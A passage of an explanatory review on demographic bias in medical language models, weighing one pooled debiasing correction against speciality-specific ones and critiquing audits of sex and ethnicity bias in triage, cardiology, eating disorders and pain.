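# Speciality-specific versus one-size-fits-all debiasing of language models in medicine

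## Bias, fine-tuning and the choice between one correction and many

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which includes a good deal of medicine. Hospitals and researchers now use or study these models for several kinds of clinical work. *Bias in Large AI Models for Medicine and Healthcare* (2025), a survey of 55 studies, lists support for diagnosis and treatment planning, conversations with patients, writing and summarising notes, and medical education. These uses all work in much the same way. A clinician or a piece of hospital software supplies a text, such as a patient's history followed by a question, and the model continues it with an answer, such as a likely diagnosis, a level of urgency or a paragraph for the record.

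A patient's history usually mentions age and sex, and sometimes ethnicity, housing or income. The model continues from this text, so these details can change its answer even when there is no clinical reason for a change. One remedy is to train the model further on cases that represent patient groups evenly. It is still unclear whether a single correction works equally well in cardiology, psychiatry and obstetrics, or whether each speciality needs its own.

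### What counts as bias

Researchers define bias in different ways. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any systematic variation in a model's output by characteristics such as gender, race or age. Taken literally, this definition would include a model that asks only women about pregnancy. *Bias in Large AI Models for Medicine and Healthcare* limits the term to systematic errors, stereotypes or prejudices that disadvantage a group. The survey also warns that hiding sex or race from a medical model can harm patients, because sex can affect how a disease presents and how well a treatment works.

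Bias in medicine is best understood as a systematic difference in how a model treats patient groups that is not medically justified. A difference is warranted if medical evidence supports it, such as a higher estimate of a disease in the group that gets it more often. The difference must also be systematic to count as bias, because one odd answer about one patient is an error and is little evidence of how the model treats a group.

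### Testing with paired cases

To look for bias, researchers write a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one patient case that differ only in a stated attribute such as sex or ethnicity. In an invented example, a 58-year-old man fell off a bicycle an hour ago. An X-ray shows a closed fracture of the forearm, he rates the pain at eight out of ten, and he has no allergies and takes no regular medicines. The model is asked whether the doctor should offer a strong opioid. The other version changes only "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she". If the model recommends the opioid for the man and paracetamol for the woman, the injury can't explain the difference. Researchers can also imply identity through a name. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) stated race and sex in some cases and implied them in others with names such as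 Emily Walsh or Jamal Washington.

A single pair proves little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and so can answer the same question differently. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen invented cases ten times each without changing a word. The model's decision differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs, a background rate they call the instability floor. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution over controlled drugs.

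The floor makes it surprisingly hard to read bias off the share of pairs in which the answer changes, known as the flip rate. Suppose that the model recommends the opioid in 60% of runs for the man and 50% of runs for the woman. With one run of each, the two answers will disagree half the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50). But two runs of the man's case already disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and two runs of the woman's case 50% of the time, which averages 49%. A ten-point gap in treatment has added a single point to the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general rule for yes-or-no decisions:

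expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + δ²

Here δ is the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.1. Counting the direction of the disagreements is more informative. In 100 such pairs, only the man will get the opioid in about 30 and only the woman in about 20. The same arithmetic complicates comparisons between specialities, because a field with many close calls will show more disagreements than a field of clear-cut decisions, even if sex makes no difference in either.

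### How much bias audits have found

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine ran nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*). The models sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation more often than in a physicians' baseline or in the same case without a label (Healthcare Innovation, *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*, 2025, citing the study's abstract). For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with a high-income label.

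Omar, Sorin and colleagues reviewed 24 earlier studies and found that 22 had identified bias, though they caution that studies with negative results are published less often. Several of the 24 also examined tasks not closely related to patient care, such as writing letters of recommendation and advising students. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o.

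There are also null results. In November 2026 Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain cases, comparing a white man with patients of other identities. The larger of their two studies made 1,386 such comparisons, and none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Their evidence is firmer for pain ratings than for opioids, where the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The emergency audit used different models, patient labels and questions, any of which could account for the contrast with these results, so the two audits do not establish that bias is strong in one field and absent in the other.

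### How fine-tuning changes a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to turn an input text into a probability for each possible next word. *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations* (Medeiros Neto, Barros and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. Pre-training sets the weights using vast amounts of general text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them using a smaller, chosen set of examples.

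In the most common version, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example prompts together with the answers they want, as Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, explain. For each example, the training software calculates how much probability the model currently gives to the wanted answer and converts this into a penalty, the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a likely answer costs almost nothing and an unlikely one costs a lot. The software then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

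new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

It repeats this over batches of examples, often going through the whole set more than once.

The broken forearm example shows how fine-tuning can reduce bias. Suppose physicians judge the opioid right for both patients, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. The losses are about 0.22 (−ln 0.8) and 0.69 (−ln 0.5), so the woman's version changes the weights more. With enough steps, both probabilities approach 1 and the gap between them shrinks. A training set with many such pairs has the same effect across many conditions. But where the right answer differs between men and women, training on the same answer for both teaches the model a mistake.

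Fairly small training sets can have large effects, at least on narrow tasks. Savage and colleagues used 300 training examples to help Meta's Llama 3 distinguish descriptions of patients with a urinary tract infection from descriptions of patients who only had white cells in the urine. The model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.63 to 0.98. On another task, judging how urgently a patient's message needed a reply, supervised fine-tuning with 1,300 examples left the score about the same (0.81 before, 0.79 after). These scores measure accuracy rather than fairness, but they give some reason to doubt that the same procedure will work equally well everywhere.

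A standard model uses the same weights across specialities, so a training step that lowers the loss on a skin case also changes, usually by a tiny amount, what the model will write about a pregnancy or a heart attack. Over thousands of steps, these changes can add up to something noticeable. Spillover is a change, good or bad, in a bias other than the one the correction targets.

Full fine-tuning may update every weight in a model, whereas parameter-efficient methods update only a small number. Some of these methods leave the original weights unchanged and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that hospital software could swap in or out. A hospital could then use one model with a different bias correction for each department.

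### Pooled and speciality-specific debiasing

Debiasing is any change to a model, its training or its instructions that aims to reduce unwarranted differences between patient groups. Pooled, or "one-size-fits-all", debiasing applies one correction, trained on cases from many specialities, to all of them. In speciality-specific debiasing, developers define, train or choose a correction separately for each speciality. This does not have to involve fine-tuning. A psychiatry department could add its own written instruction to every prompt, which would leave the model's weights unchanged. *Decoding large language models for radiology* draws this distinction between prompting and fine-tuning.

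A single pooled correction can use all the available cases. If developers have 1,400 suitable cases and divide them evenly among 28 specialities, each correction gets only 50. With a pooled correction, a hospital also has only one corrected model to test and maintain, and nobody needs to decide whether a patient with depression after a heart attack belongs to psychiatry or cardiology. Separate corrections may fit better, though, because bias may take a different form in each speciality, and an average over all of them may fit none particularly well.

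### Three claims that need different evidence

The case for separate corrections rests on three claims, which writers often treat as one: that bias differs between specialities, that one correction has different effects in different specialities, and that speciality-specific correction works better than pooled correction. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) fine-tuned a model on pooled cases and reported that gender bias in its explanations varied by speciality, falling in some after the training and growing in others. They concluded that the problem "may require a speciality-specific approach rather than a one-size-fits-all solution". Their introduction goes further, describing the variation as "necessitating domain-specific debiasing strategies". But they did not test a speciality-specific correction in any of their four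 main experiments.

To establish that bias differs between specialities, researchers have to test one model in the same way in each field, exclude warranted differences, and use enough cases to tell a real difference from chance. Young and Matthews note that with six cases, the lowest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if identity made no difference) their test could produce was 2/64, or about 0.03, however consistent the answers were. That was not low enough to remain significant after correction for the seven patient identities they compared. A speciality with six cases in a larger data set would face the same limit. Researchers also need to compare the fields directly, because a significant gap in cardiology and a non-significant one in dermatology may only mean that there were more cardiology cases.

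To show that one correction has unequal effects, researchers need to measure bias in every speciality before and after the correction, using cases that were not in the training set. A single training run is weak evidence because the order of the examples and other random choices can change the result. A speciality that looks extreme on a first, noisy measurement will also tend to look less extreme on the next, even without a correction, so it is easy to credit the correction with the improvement. A second model, fine-tuned in the ordinary way without balanced groups, would help to separate the effect of debiasing from that of further training.

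To find out whether speciality-specific correction works better than pooled correction, researchers would have to try both. They would start from copies of one model, give some the pooled correction and others a correction for a single speciality, and test them all on the same unseen cases for accuracy as well as bias. The corrections would have to use comparable amounts of training data, or one could do better because it had more examples.

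Even good evidence of unequal bias and unequal effects cannot replace that comparison. The invented figures below show the gap between men and women in referral rates, in percentage points.

| Speciality | No correction | Pooled correction | Speciality-specific correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Psychiatry | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The starting bias differs between the two fields, and the pooled correction helps in cardiology but does harm in psychiatry. Separate corrections still do worse than the pooled one in both fields. This could easily happen if each separate correction had too few cases to learn from, or if much of the bias came from habits of wording that the two fields share. Two specialities might also start with equally large biases for different reasons, and separate corrections might then beat a pooled one even though the size of the bias would not have predicted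 it.

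## Fifty patient cases in 44 specialities: how the starting bias differs

In February 2026, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues in Oxford and Melbourne released *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, which tested whether bias differs between specialities. It used 50 patient cases covering 44 specialities and subspecialities. Clinicians wrote new cases, since a model may have seen published ones in training, and designed them so that the patient's sex should make no difference to the first steps of diagnosis. Each case gave the patient's age, complaint, history, examination and test results, with placeholders for sex and pronouns, so the same text could become a male, female or neutral version.

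The team tested gpt-4o-mini (which they call ChatGPT), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model listed only as deepseek-chat. Gpt-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, and newer models have since superseded all four. Every model answered every case ten times at each of three temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 1.0 the model picks words in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated, and at 0.2 it nearly always picks the most likely one.

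### The three experiments

In the first experiment, the model read the neutral version of a case and had to answer "male" or "female". The second experiment used the same texts but also allowed the answer "abstain". In the third, the model read a version that stated the patient's sex and listed five possible diagnoses, likeliest first. The researchers merged synonyms, ranked the diagnoses by their median position over the ten runs, and kept the top five for each sex. They then compared the man's list with the woman's. These are the results at temperature 0.5:

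| Model | Answered "female" when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | Pairs of lists with different diagnoses | Average overlap of the lists (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 100% | 78% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% | 58% | 0.74 |
| Claude | 59% | 84% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Gemini | 36% | 80% | 58% | 0.78 |

The answers to the forced choice varied widely by speciality. All four models answered "female" every time in psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology, and "male" every time in cardiology and urology. They agreed less in other fields. In pulmonology, DeepSeek and Gemini answered "male" all 20 times, but Claude did so only 11 times. In endocrinology, "female" answers ranged from 12 out of 20 for DeepSeek to 20 out of 20 for Claude.

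Tsintsiper and colleagues describe cardiology as frequently labelled female in their discussion section, but their results section reports it as 100% male in every model. The abstract matches the results, so the mistake is probably in the discussion.

It is also debatable whether a unanimous answer shows bias. Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that real disease rates cannot explain it, because depression and anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men. But someone guessing the sex of patients with a condition twice as common in women would be right most often by saying "female" every time. A model could therefore answer "female" ten times out of ten without overestimating how many patients are women.

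Exaggeration is easier to detect when a model invents the patients, because researchers can compare the share of women among them with the share among real patients. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Sorich, 2025) examined 36,000 cases generated by two newer models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and found that they frequently reproduced racial and gender stereotypes about common diseases. Scimex's press summary, *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*, describes a "consistent exaggeration of the majority gender". This supports the suspicion that models overstate real differences, but it does not show that they did so in these 50 cases.

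### Ten repeats are not ten cases

If each of the 44 specialities has at least one of the 50 cases, at least 38 have exactly one. The 20 answers per model in endocrinology and pulmonology come from two cases, each run ten times. In most of the other specialities, a result of 100% means that the model gave the same answer ten times to the same text.

Repeating a case shows how consistently a model responds to it, but not how the model would respond to another case in the same field. A psychiatry case about panic attacks might get "female" every time, and one about alcohol withdrawal might get "male" every time. Claude's 11 "male" answers in pulmonology could include ten for one patient and one for the other. Agreement between the four models doesn't solve this problem, since all four were given the same few cases.

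Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. For an average over *n* cases, each run *K* times, the formula is:

variance of the average = (variance between cases + average variance within a case ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Running each case more often reduces only the variance within a case, so researchers need more cases to reduce the variance between them. When a speciality has only one case, they cannot estimate how much cases in that speciality differ.

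A significance test can make repeated answers to one patient case look like strong evidence. If a model chose at random between two options, the probability of ten identical answers would be 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With 20 identical answers, the p-value would fall to about 0.000002, but there would still be only one psychiatry patient. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that, in benchmark tests generally, researchers who count reruns as independent can make the p-value as small as they like by adding more reruns.

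The overall percentages have the same weakness. Tsintsiper and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 74% for ChatGPT's share of "female" answers. The usual formula gives that interval for 500 independent answers (50 cases times ten runs). If the model always repeated its answer to a case, there would be only 50 independent answers, and the interval would be about 57% to 83%. The wider interval is probably closer to the truth, because the overall shares hardly moved between temperatures 0.2 and 1.0, which suggests the models gave the same answer to most cases in nearly every run.

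On that stricter calculation, the results for Claude (59%) and DeepSeek (61%) are compatible with an even split, but the 34-point gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is still too large to attribute to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that models differ in which sex they assume, but much weaker evidence about any particular speciality.

### Abstention as a safeguard

ChatGPT leaned most strongly towards "female" when it had to choose, but it abstained every time it was allowed to. Its lean in the first experiment therefore depended on being unable to give the sensible answer that the text did not reveal the patient's sex. Even when it could abstain, DeepSeek named a sex in 42% of its answers, split almost evenly between female (22%) and male (20%). Claude named a sex in only 16%, but it chose "female" three times as often as "male".

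Letting a model abstain is an easy and useful safeguard when it might otherwise fill in missing information, such as when drafting a referral letter from incomplete notes. It is less useful when the record already states the patient's sex, as records usually do. Abstention is also hard to extend to diagnosis, where a model that always declined to answer would be useless.

Tsintsiper and colleagues conclude that abstention reduces explicit labelling but leaves differences in diagnosis. Their experiments can't really test the second claim. The diagnosis experiment stated the patient's sex in every case and gave the model no option to abstain, so they couldn't compare diagnoses with and without that option. The researchers also report abstention only for the 50 cases as a whole, so it is unclear whether models guess more readily in some specialities than in others.

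### Would two lists for the same patient differ?

The diagnosis lists are closer to how a doctor might actually use a model. To compare them, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of diagnoses on both lists divided by the number of different diagnoses on either. Suppose that a model lists heart attack, unstable angina, pulmonary embolism, acid reflux and pneumonia for a man with chest pain. For a woman, it replaces pneumonia with panic attack. The lists share four diagnoses and contain six different ones between them, so the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. If they shared only three, it would be 3/7, or 0.43. (The paper's own illustration, with four shared diagnoses out of five, can't occur with two lists of five different diagnoses.)

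This arithmetic makes the 78% figure for ChatGPT less dramatic. In the other 22% of pairs, both lists had the same five diagnoses and scored 1. Since the overall average was 0.66, the pairs that differed must have averaged about 0.56, which means a typical mismatch involved one or two of the five diagnoses. That could still matter to a patient if the missing diagnosis was a heart attack, but all diagnoses count equally in the similarity score.

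Some of these mismatches would probably have appeared even if the patient's sex had stayed the same. Two diagnoses may be nearly tied for fifth place on a list, and another ten runs could change which one is included. Repeating the runs for the male version and comparing the two lists would measure this, but Tsintsiper and colleagues report no such same-sex control.

The temperature results suggest that random variation matters a lot. For the same patients, the share of ChatGPT's pairs with different diagnoses rose from 62% at temperature 0.2 to 90% at 1.0, and the average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.50. Even at 0.2, between 54% and 66% of pairs differed, depending on the model, and without a control we can't tell how much of this was due to sex.

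Newer models vary between runs too. In *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios*, researchers gave each model the same 39 tasks three times. GPT-5.3's answers differed slightly on 16 tasks and substantially on two, while DeepSeek-R1's differed slightly on 17 and substantially on three.

Rerunning an identical case is only a partial control, because a model may respond to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also tested two Llama models on 100 cases, comparing several kinds of edit, including changes of gender and writing style, with identical reruns and with paraphrases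 of similar length. Fourteen effects exceeded the variation between identical runs, but 12 of them disappeared when compared with the paraphrases.

The gender effects in that smaller test, like some others, could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing. Gender may still have had an effect, since Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their medical samples were small and that a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning. The similarity scores for the 50 cases do not measure the direction of the changes, which is more informative than the number of changes. Tsintsiper and colleagues also do not break down the diagnosis lists by speciality, so their evidence about specialities comes entirely from the forced guesses.

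### Audits with more cases per field

Some other studies report results by speciality but have the same shortage of cases. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) told models to act as male, female or neither, then asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to a case. In neurology, one model said it was relevant in 0%, 33.3% or 50% of cases, depending on the role it was given. Those figures would fit a sample of six cases, in which one changed answer moves the rate by about 17 points.

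Audits of a single field can be much larger. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 recommendations that models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 705 dental X-rays. The analysis accounted for many recommendations being about the same image. Race and sex labels had statistically significant effects, but the largest was less than 6% of the distance between neighbouring categories on the rating scale. The audit covers only dentistry, so it can't show whether the effects would be larger in other specialities.

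The best comparison between clinical areas comes from emergency care. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 counterfactual pairs from a Boston hospital's records by changing the patient's sex and first name. Five models rated each case's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). The researchers sorted the cases into eight types of complaint, averaging nearly 1,200 pairs each.

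They then counted the pairs in which the woman received the less urgent rating and divided by the number in which the man did. A ratio of 1 means that the disagreements were balanced. Two of the models showed a clear lean against women:

| Complaint | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 4.83 | 9.10 |
| Abdominal pain | 1.76 | 2.41 |
| Psychiatric | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| All complaints | 1.34 | 2.15 |

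Young and Matthews predicted before testing that chest pain and psychiatric cases would show the largest gaps, but they were right only about chest pain. DeepSeek's ratio for chest pain comes from 91 pairs that went against women and 10 that went the other way. Each pair is a separate case, so the usual statistics apply, and a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 5 to 17. Even the lower end is well above the model's ratio for all complaints. The absolute gap is smaller than a ratio of nine might suggest. If chest pain made up an eighth of all pairs, the surplus of 81 pairs against women would be about 7% of the chest pain pairs.

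The other three models showed no consistent bias by complaint. A hospital therefore can't assume that chest pain is the problem area for the model it uses.

This audit also included controls that the 50-case study lacked. When Young and Matthews ran 499 cases twice through Gemini without changing anything, two ratings changed (0.4%). Swapping one woman's name for another's, or one man's for another's, changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings, almost as many as changing only the patient's sex (11.0%). The figures for Gemini were 18.5% and 19.2%, although these runs used a different online service from the original ones, which may itself have changed some ratings.

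In DeepSeek, changing only the patient's sex made the woman's rating less urgent more often than the man's (a ratio of 1.57), whereas the effects of name swaps were balanced between the sexes (1.02). In Gemini, changing only the sex produced no lean, and ratings leaned against women only when name and sex changed together. The researchers report these controls for all complaints combined, so the chest pain figures have no same-sex baseline of their own.

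Complaints do not correspond exactly to specialities, since a patient with chest pain may need a cardiologist, a lung specialist or neither. The audit also does not establish which of the two ratings was right for each patient. Even so, it provides much stronger evidence than the 50 cases do that bias can differ between areas of medicine, at least in some models.

The psychiatric results also suggest caution about using a model's guesses of patients' sex to decide where it needs correction. In the 50-case study, all four models always guessed that the psychiatry patient was a woman. In emergency care, the two models that leaned against women did so much less for psychiatric complaints than for chest pain. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different models and cases. They do suggest that a strong association between a field and one sex need not lead to treatment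 that is just as unequal.

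## Heart disease, eating disorders and pain: how the right answer differs between fields

Many diagnoses are more likely in one sex than the other, so a model's answers for men and women should sometimes differ. Developers therefore need to know the right answers before they make a model's answers more equal.

### Useful and harmful patterns

Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) made an early version of this argument in *What Do You See in this Patient?*. They tested three models that read hospital admission notes and estimate the probability of each diagnosis and of death. In a test set of 9,829 notes, they changed only the patient's age, gender or ethnicity and measured the effect on the estimates.

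One of the models, BioBERT, gave men a lower probability of urinary tract disorders, which is plausible given the anatomy. But BioBERT and another model, CORe, lowered their estimates for many diagnoses when the note described the patient as African American, which could lead to worse treatment. All three models predicted a lower risk of death for transgender patients. The training data mentioned only seven such patients, most fairly young, so the models could badly underestimate the risk for an older one.

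A correction that made the models ignore identity would remove all these patterns, including the useful one. van Aken and colleagues concluded that developers can't debias clinical text in the same way as ordinary language. They wanted medical professionals to help decide which characteristics are real risk factors and how much each should affect a prediction. They didn't test any debiasing methods, so their work doesn't show how to achieve this.

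### The same rule for two conditions

Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men come to a clinic with the same vague symptoms. A developer has trained the clinic's model to give identical answers for both sexes, so it gives everyone the average risk. The invented figures below apply this rule to two diseases:

| | Women who have it | Men who have it | Model's estimate for everyone | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
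| Equally common in both sexes | 80 | 80 | 8% | None |
| Three times as common in women | 120 | 40 | 8% | Too low for women (12%), too high for men (4%) |

If the clinic tests everyone with a risk of at least 10%, the rule does no harm for the equally common disease. For the other disease, it leaves 120 sick women untested whom the clinic would have tested if it had used accurate estimates. Accurate estimates would still leave all the men untested, including the 40 who are ill. Overstating the men's risk as 8% wouldn't change that, but the clinic could help them by asking more questions or testing at a lower threshold.

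A difference in prevalence also matters less as the evidence about a patient gets stronger. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

A finding's strength is how many times more common it is in people with the disease than in people without it. For the disease that is more common in women, the odds start at 12 to 88 for a woman and 4 to 96 for a man. A finding of strength 3 raises the probabilities to 29% and 11%, so a large difference is still warranted. Findings with a combined strength of 1,000 raise them to 99% and 98%. A model that then diagnosed the woman but not the man would be biased, even though the disease is more common in women.

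General tests of fairness rarely allow for this. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 such tests for language models and found that in 32 the ideal was to treat all groups identically. They also wrote 16,000 questions, half of which called for a distinction between groups. When they told three large models to avoid bias, the models did worse on nearly every set of questions that called for a distinction. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation might now say neither sex was.

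Conversely, prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to identify differences where there were none. Wang and colleagues concluded that a single prompt is unlikely to tell a model when a distinction is appropriate. Their questions covered law, religion, work and culture but not medical reasons for treating groups differently, so they are only indirect evidence about clinical models. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) questions the common view that models fail such tests because they cannot recognise relevant differences. The reversed answers support that doubt, since the models had answered correctly before the instruction was added.

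### Heart disease in women

In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write short cases about patients with 15 cardiovascular conditions. They ran ten wordings of the request 100 times each per condition, producing 15,000 cases for each model. They compared the share of male patients in these cases with US figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a national database of hospital stays.

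| Condition | Model | Men in the invented cases | Men among US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | GPT-4 | 90% | about 50% |
| High blood pressure | GPT-4 | 88% | about 49% |
| Heart attack | GPT-4o | 93% | about 61% |

GPT-4 included too many men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o included too many men in 11, by an average of 19 points, and too many women in the other four, by 17 points.

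The heart attack figure could come from exaggerating a real male majority, but heart failure and high blood pressure have no male majority to exaggerate. The differences for those two conditions are clearly unwarranted, and they could teach medical students to expect the wrong patients. But the researchers chose conditions with known or suspected sex differences, so 14 out of 15 is probably not typical of cardiology.

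Prevalence is a sensible benchmark for invented cases, but the official figures may contain the bias researchers hope to detect. Suppose a heart condition is equally common in both sexes, and doctors recognise it in 80% of the men who have it but only 40% of the women. Hospital records will then show twice as many diagnosed men as women. A model that matched those records would pass the test while reproducing the doctors' mistakes. For this reason, van Aken and colleagues did not judge their models against the recorded diagnoses.

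Population surveys can help, since they include some people who never get to a hospital. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of Chinese language models, compared 8,289 invented cases with nationally representative surveys for each disease. But surveys that count only people who report a doctor's diagnosis still miss undiagnosed patients.

Prevalence is also a poor guide to whether a model has diagnosed a particular patient correctly. To test diagnostic accuracy, Krieger and colleagues took the notes of 50 real heart patients from a single hospital and made a male and a female version of each. GPT-4o listed the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times for each version, and the researchers compared the average position of the patient's actual diagnosis. The difference was significant for 11 of the 50 notes. The actual diagnosis ranked lower for the woman in eight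 of these and lower for the man in three, all of which involved blood clots in the lungs or deep veins.

The largest gap was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Its average position was 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man. These aneurysms are more common in men, so ranking one lower for a woman might be warranted if the note was vague, but doing so would still be dangerous for this patient, who did have one. Other gaps were tiny. The abstract lists coronary artery disease first among the conditions that GPT-4o diagnosed less accurately in women, but its positions were 3.06 for the woman and 3.03 for the man.

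In the note about a smaller type of heart attack, the right diagnosis had an average position of 10.9 for the woman and 10.5 for the man on GPT-4o's list of ten. This means GPT-4o often left it out for both sexes, so making its answers more equal would do little for either patient.

Only one aneurysm patient appears in the significant results, and the overall tendency against women is also uncertain. If each of the 11 differences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time.

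In four of the 11 notes, GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the average position of anxiety or panic disorder was 6.5 for the woman and 8.1 for the man. Anxiety is more common in women, which could justify a small difference. But doctors have a history of mistaking women's heart disease for anxiety, and a model trained on their notes may make the same mistake. The researchers checked only the 11 notes that already showed a difference, so they can't say how common this is.

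### Eating disorders and the patients models miss

Anorexia and bulimia are closer to the 3-to-1 example. *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues, 2025) reports that men account for roughly 10% to 25% of cases, and 25% would mean three women for every man. The true share could be higher, because researchers began to study men systematically only in this century and doctors may still overlook them. The usual worry is that a model will overlook men too.

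Schnepper and colleagues took 30 published eating disorder cases, 28 of them originally about women. They wrote four versions of each, varying the gender of the patient and of the partner the patient lived with. GPT-4, in the role of a clinical psychologist, then filled in two questionnaires about every patient. Its average severity ratings were almost identical for men (5.65) and women (5.61) on a scale from 0 to 6, but both were so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference.

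GPT-4 rated men's mental quality of life lower, at 12.8 out of 100 against 15.1 for women. Estimates of the smallest difference that matters to patients range from 3 to 9 points, so this gap is probably too small to be important. The difference (p = 0.04) would also not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing two questionnaires. The partner's sex made no significant difference on either questionnaire. Many of the texts already stated that the patient had anorexia, so we can't tell from this study whether GPT-4 would miss the diagnosis in a man.

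McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, tested diagnosis directly. They gave 1,152 invented cases to ten models from five developers and asked for the single most likely diagnosis. The clinical text stayed the same while the introduction changed the patient's gender, ethnicity, age, income, English and place of residence. Half the cases described anorexia plainly, and the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. The other half were ambiguous, and there the results differed widely:

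| Patients in ambiguous cases | Anorexia | Major depression | Any other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17.5% | 37.4% | 45.1% |
| Men | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |

Anorexia is more common in women, so Bayes' rule would predict that the same symptoms are more likely to mean anorexia in a woman than in a man, with a larger difference when the symptoms are vague. These models diagnosed it more often in men, so prevalence can't justify the gap.

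It is less clear that they missed more women. The last column, which is calculated by subtraction, includes other eating disorders, such as atypical anorexia and a condition in which people restrict food without worrying about their weight, so some women without an anorexia diagnosis may still have received one that would lead to suitable care. The right answer is also debatable. In the researchers' printed example of an ambiguous text, the patient has a reduced appetite after a stressful event and "denies preoccupation with food or weight". Many clinicians would hesitate to call that anorexia, and a model that diagnosed it more often in men may have overdiagnosed them.

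Ethnicity had larger effects than gender. The models diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of Asian, 25.4% of white, 15.6% of Black and 7.4% of Latine patients ("Latine" is the researchers' gender-neutral term for Latino and Latina). They diagnosed depression in 71% of Latine and 62% of Black patients, compared with 24.8% of white patients. The gender gap also reversed among Latine patients, and the models diagnosed anorexia in 1% of the men and 13.8% of the women.

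These differences are much bigger than those in the GPT-4 study, but forcing a model to give one diagnosis can turn a slight preference into a completely different answer. The 576 ambiguous cases combined 192 patient descriptions with just three styles of clinical text, so they represent far fewer than 576 distinct clinical stories. The models were fairly old and included GPT-3.5 Turbo but nothing from the GPT-5 family. McCalla and colleagues also found that two of the ten models diagnosed anorexia more often in women, unlike most of the others.

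This makes it hard to decide what a correction should aim for. Increasing anorexia diagnoses for men would widen the gap in most of these models, and increasing them for women would not help Latine men, the group least likely to receive the diagnosis.

### Pain, where identical answers are usually right

Pain relief is one of the clearest cases for equal treatment, since neither race nor sex is a reason to leave someone in more pain. Clinicians have often treated pain unequally. Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which women and men reported similar pain, but 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid.

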